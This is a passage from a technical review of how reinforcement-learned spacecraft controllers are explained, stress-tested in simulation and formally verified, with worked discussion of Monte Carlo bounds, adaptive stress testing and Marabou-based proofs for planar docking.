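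The problem is worse for spacecraft that coast. The three-level, 1 N inspectors that Hamilton and colleagues trained in their earlier study left all thrusters off in at least 97 per cent of steps. A copy that never fires would therefore have a fidelity of at least 97 per cent but miss every burn. Fidelity should be reported separately for the steps with thrust, alongside the copy's own delta-v, coverage and closest approach. If thrust is continuously variable, the comparison also needs a tolerance, and a loose one would count a forced hold as a coast.

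One version of the procedure gives more weight to states where the worst action would do the most harm, which would suit a deputy close to its chief. It needs a value estimate for every action in a state. PPO, which most of the spacecraft studies use, doesn't produce these estimates, so an engineer would have to train a separate model to provide them.

If a simple rule flies the spacecraft well enough, engineers could deploy it instead of the network. The assessor could then read the actual controller and would no longer need to check how faithfully the rule imitates the network.

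### Maps of the training process

Loss-landscape maps describe how training went, which can help when it fails. A network's loss is the error that training tries to reduce. It depends on thousands of weights, so nobody can plot it in full. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, plot a slice of it,

$$f(a, b) = L(w_0 + a\,p + b\,q)$$

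where $w_0$ is a reference set of weights, and $p$ and $q$ are the two directions in which the weights moved most during training. The result looks like a map of hills and valleys. They draw one map for the critic and one for the actor, and also plot the critic's prediction errors against the actor's weights and the spacecraft's states.

They tested the method on simulated attitude control of a spacecraft that has captured a piece of debris, so the learner doesn't know how the combined object's mass is distributed. The task was to correct a 20° attitude error. They trained a basic algorithm and three versions with features added to steady training. All four failed, with torques close to their limits.

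The added features smoothed the critic's landscape and reduced its prediction errors, so training appeared to improve, but the spacecraft still went out of control. Unlike the training curves, the maps showed that the actor's landscape in every version was a wedge-shaped valley, steep in one direction and nearly flat in the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that this shape pushes the policy towards the torque limit. They suggest penalising control effort more strongly, rescaling the network's output or penalising torques near the limit.

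They did not try these remedies, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. They also had no successful controller to compare with, so the same wedge might appear even when training works. The map of the actor uses the final critic's predictions of cost, not the true cost, and these predictions were poor in some of the states that mattered.

Another possible cause is that the controller was trained with too short a horizon. At full torque, a spacecraft with these properties could complete the turn in about two seconds, but the discount factor is 0.95 per step of 0.01 seconds, so a penalty one second ahead counts for only 0.6 per cent of its value. In Pilone and Bucchioni's inspection task, too short a horizon hid the benefit of coasting, and something similar could be happening here. Retraining with a longer horizon would test this idea, just as retraining with an effort penalty would test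 Liu and colleagues' explanation.

### From a suggested cause to a tested one

Attributions, simple copies and maps suggest causes without establishing them. Suppose the policy in the braking example now brakes with 1 N whenever the deputy is close, regardless of speed. In its recorded flights, the deputy always slows down as it approaches, so half the records are close and slow and the other half are far and fast. The average command is 0.5 N. When the deputy is close and slow, knowing only that it is close raises the average to 1 N, but so does knowing only that it is slow, because a slow deputy is always close in these records. Each input is therefore credited with 0.25 N, so speed gets half the credit even though the policy ignores it.

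Speed gets some of the credit because Qian and colleagues average over states that are consistent with the known inputs. This avoids evaluating the policy in situations that never occur, but it also credits any input that merely correlates with the real cause. If the missing input is instead drawn at random from the records, speed gets no credit and distance gets the full 0.5 N. However, that calculation relies on the policy's commands for unfamiliar combinations of inputs, such as close and fast, where a real network might output anything.

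The best reply to the objection is to test what the explanation predicts. In the example, an assessor can start the simulated deputy close and fast, and then close and slow. The policy gives the same command in both cases, so its command doesn't depend on speed there. Changing the simulated starting speed is better than feeding the network a false speed reading, because the resulting state is physically possible and the inputs are consistent with one another.

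*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a common way to test an explanation. Researchers remove the inputs that the explanation marks as critical and check that performance drops substantially. They then remove only the other inputs and check that performance hardly changes. For spacecraft, they should judge performance by delta-v, coverage, closest approach and the type of motion, not total reward.

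The test also applies to moments in a flight. In StateMask, one of the methods Cheng and colleagues describe, a second network learns when it can replace the policy's actions with random ones without much effect on the final reward. The critical steps are those where it can't. For a deputy, setting the thrust to zero during a burn would make more sense than randomising it, and would show which burns the inspection needs.

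If two sensors carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, so removal tests can make both look unimportant. Testing inputs in pairs solves this but takes more runs. The results also hold only for the kinds of flight that the assessor tried. An input that makes no difference in a thousand flights from ordinary starting conditions could still determine whether the deputy hits the chief when the flight starts from unusual ones.

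## Searching for failures in simulation

The simplest way to look for rare failures is Monte Carlo testing, in which an assessor flies the frozen policy many times in simulation, under conditions drawn at random for each flight. Each flight has to run as a closed loop, where every command changes what the policy observes next, because an error that is harmless in one step can grow over an approach.

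### What to vary

The last column of this table applies to the 12 kg deputy with 1 N thrusters.

| Quantity | Source of the range | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position, velocity and attitude | Errors left by the previous mission phase | At 1 m/s, the deputy needs 6 m to stop |
| Mass | Full tank to empty tank | 10% more mass means 9% less acceleration |
| Inertia and centre of mass | Measurement errors, movement of fuel | A full-thrust firing 1 cm off-centre applies a torque of 0.01 N m |
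| Sensor errors | Tests of the sensors | A steady position error of 0.6 m could make the deputy miss a docking region of 0.5 m radius |
| Delay | Timing tests on the flight computer | At 0.4 m/s, the deputy moves 4 m in one 10-second step |
| Thruster faults | Failure records | A thruster stuck on for 10 s adds 0.83 m/s |

Simulated sensor errors need both noise that changes at every step and a bias that stays the same for the whole flight. A simulation with only the noise is too easy, because the errors largely cancel out over time.

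The right ranges of simulated conditions depend on the purpose of the campaign. To estimate a failure rate, the assessor needs to sample conditions with the probabilities expected during the mission. To find the controller's limits, the assessor widens the ranges until the controller fails. Copying the ranges from the training simulator serves neither purpose well, because it tests the controller only on conditions it was trained on.

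Rare faults need their own campaign. If a thruster fault occurs in one flight out of 1,000, then 30,000 random flights include only about 30 with the fault. It is better to force the fault in every flight of a separate campaign and combine the results,

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure} \mid c)$$

where $c$ runs over the cases, such as "no fault" and "one thruster stuck on". If the policy fails in 10 per cent of the flights with the fault, that fault adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate.

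A presentation from INCOSE, the systems engineering society, suggests simulating other faults, including degraded sensors, power shortages and communication blackouts. For long transfers, an obvious addition is missed thrust, a period when the engine is unexpectedly off. *A Neural-Network-Based Controller for Missed-Thrust Interplanetary Trajectory Design* describes a controller trained to reach its target despite such periods.

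### Recording failures by type

Engineers can't see what to fix from a single failure count, so it helps to sort failures by type. *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission* (2017) gives docking requirements that translate directly into failure types. The spacecraft must approach at a specific angle and closing speed, and it must finish before it enters the Earth's shadow and its cameras stop working. Collisions need a separate type. One example is NASA's DART, a rendezvous demonstrator unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name, which hit its target satellite and met only 11 of its 27 objectives.

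For each failed flight, the log should list every requirement the flight broke, in order, with the time and state at each violation. It should also include the simulation's random seed (not the training run's), so that engineers can replay the flight exactly. If the simulator crashes, the flight should count as a failure until someone finds the reason, because extreme conditions may have caused the crash.

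Simulation results have to be sorted automatically. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptive space systems, warns that simulations of such systems quickly produce more output than engineers can review by hand.

### What a campaign without failures proves

Suppose the policy fails with probability $p$ on each flight. The probability that $N$ independent flights all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is large, a clean campaign is unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against large values of $p$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value at which a clean campaign would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

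$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

or about 30,000 clean runs. The docking policy of Oestreich and colleagues, which docked from all 1,000 random starts, supports only a claim of less than 0.3 per cent.

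A good policy can fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, three times better than required, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30,000 flights without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its true rate has to be about 1 in 280,000. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 flights to support the same claim, but the assessor has to choose that plan before seeing the results. If engineers retrain the policy after a failure, it is a new policy and the count restarts from zero.

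The bound also rests on assumptions that more flights can't check.

- The flights are independent. Flying 300 noise sequences from each of 100 starts gives 30,000 flights but tests only 100 starts.
- The starts and disturbances follow the same distribution as in the mission. Suppose one start in 1,000 lies in a region where the policy fails 5 per cent of the time, and the policy never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, which meets the requirement, but a mission that begins in that region has a 1 in 20 chance of failure.
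- The simulator is right about everything that matters. If it leaves out a delay, all 30,000 flights leave it out.
- The failure check catches every failure, including those between two recorded states.
- Nobody used these flights to choose the policy.

### A campaign of 100,000 flights

Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the larger recent campaigns, with 100,000 simulated flights for each case. Their controller is only partly learned. A conventional optimiser plans the trajectory, and a network trained with PPO supplies corrections to it. The command at step $k$ is

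$$u_k = \bar{u}_k + K_k\,(x_k - \bar{x}_k)$$

where $\bar{u}_k$ is the planned command plus a correction from the network, $x_k - \bar{x}_k$ is the spacecraft's departure from its reference path, and $K_k$ is a matrix from the network that sets how strongly to respond.

A chance constraint is a limit that must hold with a given probability, here 95 per cent. To check one, Chaudhary and colleagues sort the results of all the flights and see whether the value 95 per cent of the way up the list is within the limit. This works for any uncertainty that a computer can sample.

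The main case is a 349-day transfer from Earth to Mars, with burns about 17 days apart. The starting errors are large, with a standard deviation of 1.5 million km in position and 94 m/s in velocity on each axis. The spacecraft has to arrive within Mars's sphere of influence, which extends about 577,000 km from the planet. Training used groups of 512 flights with random starts. The test used new flights and added random disturbances during flight that were absent from training.

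All 100,000 flights arrived inside the limit. The results table gives the success rate as 1.00, which could be rounded up from a result with as many as 500 failures, but it also gives the largest miss as 397,280 km, which is inside the limit. With no failures in that many flights, the bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 33,000. A second policy, trained and tested with uniformly distributed starting errors instead of bell-shaped ones, also had no failures, and its largest miss was 404,500 km.

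Chaudhary and colleagues then multiplied the disturbances until the first policy failed. Besides the arrival limit, they required the spread of final positions and velocities to stay within a set size.

| Disturbance level | Flights inside the limit | 95th-percentile miss (km) | Final spread acceptable | 95th-percentile delta-v (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 221,240 | Yes | 12.660 |
| 1 (normal) | 100% | 220,250 | Yes | 12.659 |
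| 15 | 100% | 255,390 | Yes | 12.653 |
| 29.7 | 100% | 357,350 | No | 12.636 |
| 48.9 | 94.9% | 577,630 | No | 12.598 |
| 60 | 61.4% | 742,370 | No | 12.568 |

The policy withstood 15 times the normal disturbance, but that is still fairly mild because the normal disturbance hardly affects the flights. The last column is a good reason to record several measures, because delta-v fell slightly as more flights missed Mars.

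The constraints are weaker than they may appear. The 95 per cent requirement on engine power applies to each burn separately, so more than 5 per cent of flights could exceed the limit at least once. In the second case, a 20-second rocket landing, only the average path has to stay inside a cone above the landing site, so individual flights could have left the cone without counting as failures. Chaudhary and colleagues note that a stricter mission could check every flight.

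The simulation also gave the controller the spacecraft's exact state, with no navigation error. The network itself received the average and spread of all the simulated flights. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that a navigation filter could provide these inputs on board, but a filter estimates the state of one spacecraft, so the network would receive inputs unlike those in the test. Flying the corrections recorded in the campaign as a fixed schedule would avoid this problem. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their guarantees as empirical and dependent on the simulator and the assumed uncertainty.

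### Searching for the most likely failure

Monte Carlo testing spends almost all of its time on uneventful flights. Adaptive stress testing (AST), described in full by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, uses a second reinforcement learning algorithm that controls disturbances, such as noise or wind, and learns to make the controller fail. AST looks for the most likely way for the controller to fail, whereas the image attacks on Wang and Aouf's lander used the most damaging change of a given size, however improbable.

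Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ its probability density in state $s_t$, and $E$ the set of failure states. The objective is

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

The algorithm's reward turns this into a sum:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the flight ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

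The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, so more likely disturbances give a higher total. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the flight came to failing. Without it, all flights that don't fail look equally bad, and nothing guides the search towards a failure. The gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ has to be large, or an ordinary flight will score higher than an unlikely failure.

Lee and colleagues searched with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices as it goes.

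1. Reset the simulator to a fixed start.
2. At each step, choose a random-number seed, which determines the disturbance. Usually this is a seed already tried at that point, the one with the highest $Q + c\sqrt{\ln N / N_x}$. Here $Q$ is the estimated reward for choosing it, $N$ counts the visits to that point, $N_x$ counts the times the search chose this seed there, and $c$ sets how much to favour rarely tried seeds. Occasionally, the search adds a new seed.
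3. On reaching a point that isn't in the tree, add it and complete the flight with random seeds.
4. Use the flight's reward to update $Q$ for every choice along the way.
5. Repeat, keeping the best flight and its list of seeds.

Because the search controls the simulator through random seeds, it can run without access to the simulator's internals. Lee and colleagues needed this because they were testing prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and had only the compiled software.

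A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulations per encounter, found near collisions in 18. Ordinary Monte Carlo testing found none in the same computing time. In one failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first alert, so the pilot began the climb the system had advised from below the other aircraft. Searches with three aircraft found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, conflicting messages led the system to give all three pilots the same climb instruction, a problem the developers already knew about.

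The 18 per cent is the share of searches that found a failure, not the failure rate of ACAS X. A search that finds no failure is hard to interpret, because either no failure was possible from that starting point or the search missed one.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the most likely failure provides a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. This is true only if the search has found the best solution, and they warn that it can get stuck on a good solution that isn't the best. Even then, the bound applies to each path to failure separately, and many unlikely paths can add up to a high failure rate, so an assessor still needs a Monte Carlo campaign to estimate the rate.

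### Comparing a new controller with an old one

Engineers who retrain a policy need to know whether it now fails where the old one succeeded. Differential AST runs two simulators side by side, one for each controller, with the same seeds. Its total reward is

$$\begin{aligned} R = {} & R_E\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{new fails}\} - d_{\text{new}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{new succeeds}\} \\ & - R_E\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{old fails}\} + d_{\text{old}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{old succeeds}\} \\ & + \sum_t \left(\log p_t^{\text{new}} + \log p_t^{\text{old}}\right) \end{aligned}$$

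where each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The search therefore pushes the new controller towards failure and the old one away from it.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. With the roles reversed, they found 39 paths that led to a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The 28 paths came from 10 encounters and the 39 from 22. These encounter counts are more informative, because several of the ten paths from one encounter may be nearly identical. ACAS X also did better in large Monte Carlo studies, where it reduced the risk of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent.

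Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because the system is designed to alert pilots later than TCAS. This avoids unnecessary warnings but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A retrained spacecraft policy could make a similar trade-off, such as braking later to save fuel, and a differential search would look for flights in which it brakes too late.

### Setting up a search for a docking policy

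There appears to be no published use of AST on a learned spacecraft controller. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied it to software that predicts an aircraft's path. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* reports that NASA centres, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, are exploring related methods for highly autonomous systems. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), published in October, still describes AST as emerging and places it in the early simulation phase, when each run uses few resources.

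The closest template for docking is an example from Koren and colleagues. A trained network balances a pole on a cart while the search pushes the cart. A docking version could work as follows.

1. Choose a start from the mission's distribution and keep it fixed for the whole search.
2. Let the search control the errors in measured position and velocity and in the delivered thrust. Express each error as a multiple $z$ of its standard deviation, taken from hardware tests.
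3. Run a separate search for each failure type. For the planar docking task, one type is breaking the speed limit.
4. Define the miss distance as the smallest margin during the flight, here the smallest value of $1 - v/(0.2 + 2nr)$, where $v$ is the deputy's speed and $0.2 + 2nr$ is the limit at distance $r$ from the chief. If the failure is not docking in time, use the time left when the deputy docked.
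5. Subtract $\tfrac{1}{2}z^2$ for every error at every step. If a flight ends without failure, also subtract 10,000 plus 1,000 times the miss distance, the values in the cart example.
6. Replay each failure, then fly many random flights from the same start to see how often it happens.

The penalty in step 5 is the logarithm of a normal probability density, without the constant term. That term is positive when an error has a small standard deviation, so including it would let the search gain reward just by making the flight longer. The penalty of 10,000 is large enough for a typical search, since ordinary noise over 200 steps with six errors each produces a total step 5 penalty of about 600.

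Step 6 is necessary because the most likely failure isn't typical. It contains almost no noise except where noise helps to cause the failure, and every real flight has more noise than that. Its calculated likelihood is therefore a poor guide to how often failures occur near that start.

Computing time may be the main obstacle. The aircraft searches covered at most 50 steps, and *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lytskjold and Mengshoel, 2023) reports that search times increase drastically for long simulations. Keeping each error constant for 50 seconds would reduce a 2,000-second docking to 40 choices. The search would still find failures caused by slowly changing errors but could miss those caused by rapid noise.

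### Repeated and unavoidable failures

AST tends to find the same failure repeatedly, and often one that no controller could have prevented. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated both problems with simulated cars at a pedestrian crossing. The standard search returned 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, and in all of them a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

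To get more variety, they rewarded each new failure for being different from earlier ones. They divided every path into $n$ segments and measured the average distance between the centres $c_i$ of matching segments:

$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert c_i^{1} - c_i^{2} \right\rVert$$

With the same number of iterations, searching with the new reward also found 6 failures in which the second car followed too closely and 4 in which the first car didn't brake enough. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. For docking, this measure has the same weakness as clustering on raw positions, so it would be better to base it on the relative-orbit quantities.

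To exclude unavoidable failures, Corso and colleagues used driving rules to decide who was at fault. A collision counted only if the car had broken the rules for more than a fixed share of the time. In a simpler scene with one car and one pedestrian, the standard search mostly found collisions that weren't the car's fault, but the car had behaved improperly in every collision found with the fault rule. Corso and colleagues tested the two remedies separately and left combining them to future work.

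Spacecraft have no equivalent traffic rules, but an assessor can exclude some failures on physical grounds. A deputy moving at 1 m/s towards a keep-out zone 5 m away can't stop in time, whatever its controller does. For less obvious cases, the assessor could use differential AST with a well-tuned conventional controller in place of the old policy, and count only failures that the conventional controller avoids. This would miss any weakness the two controllers share, so it should supplement the ordinary search.

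The search also needs a probability for every disturbance. Sensor tests provide this for noise, but the probability of a rare software fault may be a guess. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) replaced probabilities with human judgement. People labelled simulated driving situations as dangerous or not, a network was trained on the labels, and the search was rewarded for situations that the network classified as dangerous. In one of two test scenes, the median share of time the car spent breaking safety rules before a failure rose from 21 to 32 per cent. These failures involve worse behaviour, but without probabilities there is no way to tell which of them matter in practice.

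*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer full simulations because it uses a surrogate, a fast model that predicts which scenarios will cause a failure. The method simulates the most promising scenarios in full and uses the results to correct the surrogate. It found failures more efficiently across several kinds of agent, but it can adapt slowly if the first surrogate is poor. For a new spacecraft with few recorded failures, engineers would probably have to build that first surrogate from an ordinary Monte Carlo campaign.

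## Proving safety and arrival for a neural controller

Random flights and failure searches can find failures, but they cannot prove that a controller never fails. If the network is small and the dynamics are simple, software can prove that the controller won't fail from any starting state in a given set. Researchers have tried this on the planar docking task, with a 12 kg deputy and thrusters that produce up to 1 N along each of two axes.

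### Docking as two statements

Mandal and colleagues, a team from Stanford, GE Aerospace, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and other institutions, require two things of every flight. With $v_t$ for the deputy's speed and $r_t$ for its distance from the chief at time step $t$, they are

$$\forall t.\ v_t \le 0.2 + 2n\,r_t$$

$$\exists t.\ |x_t| \le 0.35 \ \wedge\ |y_t| \le 0.35$$

The first line is the safety property and the second is the liveness property. The docking region is a square with sides of 0.7 m instead of the original circle of 0.5 m radius, because the proof software works with straight edges. The square's corners are 0.495 m from the chief, so a deputy inside the square is also inside the circle.

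Obeying the speed limit takes little thrust. A deputy heading straight for the chief at 0.2 m/s has to slow by about 0.0004 m/s every second, which takes half a per cent of full thrust. Many trained networks still break the limit. In the companion study on certificates, Mandal and colleagues trained networks of seven sizes with PPO and flew each one 4,000 times. Each flight started at rest, at a random position up to 10 m from the chief along each axis, and lasted at most 2,000 steps.

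| Neurons in each hidden layer | Flights within the speed limit | Flights that docked | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Almost every network learned to dock, but how often the networks obeyed the limit shows no clear pattern with size. The table has one result per size, so the jump from 5 to 100 per cent between 32 and 64 neurons may be due as much to the random seed as to the extra neurons. The percentages are also rounded, so nearly 20 of 4,000 flights could have failed where the table shows 100 per cent.

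### What a network verifier can decide

A network verifier is a program that takes a trained network $N$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ on its outputs, and looks for an input that satisfies

$$P(x) \wedge \neg Q(N(x))$$

If the verifier finds an input allowed by $P$ for which the network violates condition $Q$, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the network meets $Q$ for every input allowed by $P$, including those between the samples of a simulation campaign. Mandal and colleagues used a verifier called Marabou.

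Verifiers work best on networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and the search becomes a system of linear inequalities that standard software solves quickly. But a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each has up to $2^{40}$ on/off patterns, about a trillion. A verifier can discard most of them together by identifying neurons that cannot switch within the given range of inputs, but the problem is NP-complete, so some queries may take impractically long.

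Everything else in the query has to be linear or piecewise linear too. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations are linear, so the deputy's next state is a linear function of its current state and thrust. The speed limit is nonlinear because calculating a speed or a distance from its components takes a square root. Mandal and colleagues approximate the length of a vector by its largest projection onto a set of fixed directions. With 400 directions, the error is at most 0.003 per cent. They always round towards caution, so they count a few safe states next to the limit as unsafe.

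To check a flight over many time steps directly, a verifier needs one copy of the network for each step, joined by the equations of motion. A 40-neuron network checked over 50 steps becomes 2,000 neurons. Mandal and colleagues consider this approach unlikely to work even with the best current verifiers. Reachability analysis, k-induction and certificates are all meant to avoid linking so many copies.

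### Enclosing every state, one step at a time

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through the flight. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe the general procedure in their paper on the tool *POLAR-Express*.

1. Take the set $X_0$ of all possible starting states.
2. Compute a set that contains every command the network can give for a state in $X_0$.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the spacecraft can pass through during the step under those commands. Call the states at the end of the step $X_1$.
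4. Repeat from $X_1$, for a fixed number of steps.

If none of the sets from step 3 contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for all the steps those sets cover. If one of the sets $X_i$ lies entirely inside the docking region, every flight has docked by step $i$.

The sets are enclosures, which contain every state the spacecraft can reach and usually some that it can't. Each step is computed from the whole of the previous enclosure, so the excess can grow quickly. Suppose the deputy starts within 11 m of the chief, on either side along a single axis, and the controller halves that distance at every step. The first command is then a move of up to 5.5 m in either direction. A tool that keeps only the range of positions and the range of commands has to allow for a deputy that is 11 m out and moves another 5.5 m outwards, so its enclosure grows to 16.5 m. After five steps the enclosure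 extends to 84 m, although the deputy must actually be within 0.35 m of the chief.

NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and RINO mainly enclose ranges of states, using more sophisticated shapes than the intervals in this example. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express also keep a Taylor polynomial that approximates how each later state depends on its starting state. This takes more computing but prevents much of the growth in the enclosures. In its developers' tests against six alternatives, on systems with up to 12 state variables, POLAR-Express was the fastest and gave the tightest enclosures.

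Mandal and colleagues tried several forms of reachability analysis on the docking task, and all failed. They could not find a forward sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region, and when working backwards they struggled to compute large enough sets of states that lead into it.

They also divided positions up to 10 m and velocities up to 1.6 m/s along each axis into cells, and drew an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first could reach the second in one step. If the arrows form no loops and none leads off the grid, every flight must end in the docking region. The main advantage of this argument over following sets for a fixed number of steps is that it has no time limit. But the grid contained loops however finely they divided it, and every cell had a path that led off the edge. An arrow from A to B and another from B to C may rely on different states within B,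 so the grid contains paths that no deputy could fly. On one such path, the deputy approached the chief for three cells, switched to moving away from it in the $y$ direction and drifted out to 10 m.

A faster control loop usually improves the controller but makes such proofs harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) explains that covering the same stretch of time takes more steps, and each step adds some excess to the enclosure. Earlier work on a camera-guided taxiing aircraft had found that raising the control frequency shrank the region where safety could be proved. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid these steps by replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a bound on its error, which lets ordinary reachability software treat the control as continuous. They report a promising verified region for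 the same aircraft, but that system has only two state variables, half as many as planar docking.

### Asking whether progress can stall

Induction starts from an arbitrary state instead of following flights from the beginning. For the speed limit, a single step is enough in principle. The verifier searches for a state within the limit whose next state exceeds it. If no such state exists, a deputy that starts within the limit stays within it forever.

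Arrival needs a measure of progress. Distance to the chief is the obvious choice, but a deputy that is moving away has to slow down before it can come back. Mandal and colleagues therefore accept either kind of progress. After $k$ steps from any state $(x_0, y_0, \dot{x}_0, \dot{y}_0)$, the new state $(x', y', \dot{x}', \dot{y}')$ has to satisfy

$$\big(|x'| + |y'|\big) - \big(|x_0| + |y_0|\big) < -\epsilon \quad\text{or}\quad \big(|\dot{x}'| + |\dot{y}'|\big) - \big(|\dot{x}_0| + |\dot{y}_0|\big) < -\epsilon$$

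for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$. The sum $|x| + |y|$ is the Manhattan distance, the length of a route that runs only parallel to the axes. It stands in for the true distance because it is piecewise linear.

Starting with $k = 1$, they used Marabou to search for a state from which neither quantity falls. If it found one, they tried the next $k$, up to 20. They covered positions up to 25 m and velocities up to 0.2 m/s along each axis, and split this range into smaller regions wherever the search timed out. The condition held in all 71 resulting regions, with $k$ between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and the total was about 3.8 hours. The regions near the chief were the hardest.

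Mandal and colleagues describe this as a way to verify liveness, but they prove from it only that the Manhattan distance must fall at some point. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to fall by at least $\epsilon$ again and again until it was negative, which is impossible. That doesn't guarantee that the deputy arrives. A deputy that behaved like a ball bouncing on a floor 2 m from the chief would meet the condition, since it slows down on the way out and gets closer on the way back, but it would never dock.

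They acknowledge this gap and propose a second condition, which they leave to future work. It requires that once the deputy starts getting closer, it gets closer by at least $\epsilon$ within some number of steps. Even together, the two conditions would not guarantee arrival without a limit on how far the deputy can retreat between approaches.

Another gap is that the argument requires the condition to hold at every state along the flight, but the check covers only a limited range of states. At 25 m from the chief, the speed limit allows 0.25 m/s, so a deputy can leave the verified range without breaking the limit. The condition also can't hold for a deputy at rest at the chief, where neither quantity can fall any further, so the check has to exclude at least a small area around that state.

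### Why spiral paths are hard to prove

The first network that Mandal and colleagues tried to verify had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification took a long time, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples for every $k$ they tried. In one of these, the deputy started 0.74 m from the chief, almost at rest, then moved steadily away and turned round only many steps later.

Controllers for this task often approach in a spiral, which may be safe and end in docking but is hard to verify by induction. The deputy's progress shows only after a large part of a turn, so $k$ has to be large, and every extra step adds another copy of the network to the query. The Manhattan distance makes this worse. When the deputy crosses the $x$ axis, $|x|$ is falling but $|y|$ starts to rise, so the sum falls only if the deputy is moving inwards faster than sideways. On a gentle spiral, the sum therefore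 rises at every crossing, even if the deputy's true distance from the chief shrinks all the time. This fits Mandal and colleagues' observation that counterexamples typically lay in a cone-shaped region where the deputy was close to the chief along one axis.

Polar coordinates would have let them use the true distance, and they trained a network that worked in these coordinates. But the equations of motion became highly nonlinear, and the linear approximations were too complicated to verify.

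They changed the controller instead. They cut the hidden layers to 20 neurons each, switched to ReLU neurons, started training flights 5 m from the chief instead of 150 m, and removed the deputy's speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs. They also rewarded changes in Manhattan distance $d$ instead of true distance:

$$R_t = \varphi(d_t) - \varphi(d_{t-1}), \qquad \varphi(d) = 2\left(2^{-d/5} + 2^{-d/0.5}\right)$$

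The new controller flew almost directly to the chief from that counterexample's starting state, and it is the one that passed in all 71 regions.

Mandal and colleagues credit the straighter path mostly to the reward, which is doubtful. If the reward is summed over a flight without discounting, all its terms cancel except the first and last, so a spiral and a straight line between the same two points receive the same total. The reward favours the straight path only because discounting gives early progress more weight. They made the other changes at the same time, and training with one change at a time would show which of them straightened the path.

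Designing for proof in this way may conflict with saving fuel. Induction works well for a controller that pushes straight to the chief in under a minute. A controller that uses orbital motion to save fuel coasts along curved paths for a large part of an orbit, or thousands of one-second steps, and may get no closer for much of that time.

### A certificate that falls at every step

Both gaps in the induction argument disappear if a single quantity falls at every step of every flight. Distance and speed don't always fall, but a more complicated function of the state might, and a second neural network can learn it.

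Mandal and colleagues call such a function $V$ a reach-while-avoid certificate. Let $X_I$ be the set of starting states, $X_G$ the goal, $X_U$ the unsafe states, $\pi$ the controller and $f(x, \pi(x))$ the state one step after $x$. For some numbers $\alpha > \beta$ and $\epsilon > 0$, the certificate has to satisfy three conditions:

$$V(x) \le \beta \quad \text{for every } x \in X_I$$

$$V(x) \le \beta \ \Rightarrow\ V(x) - V\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) \ge \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \notin X_G$$

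$$V(x) \ge \alpha \quad \text{for every } x \in X_U$$

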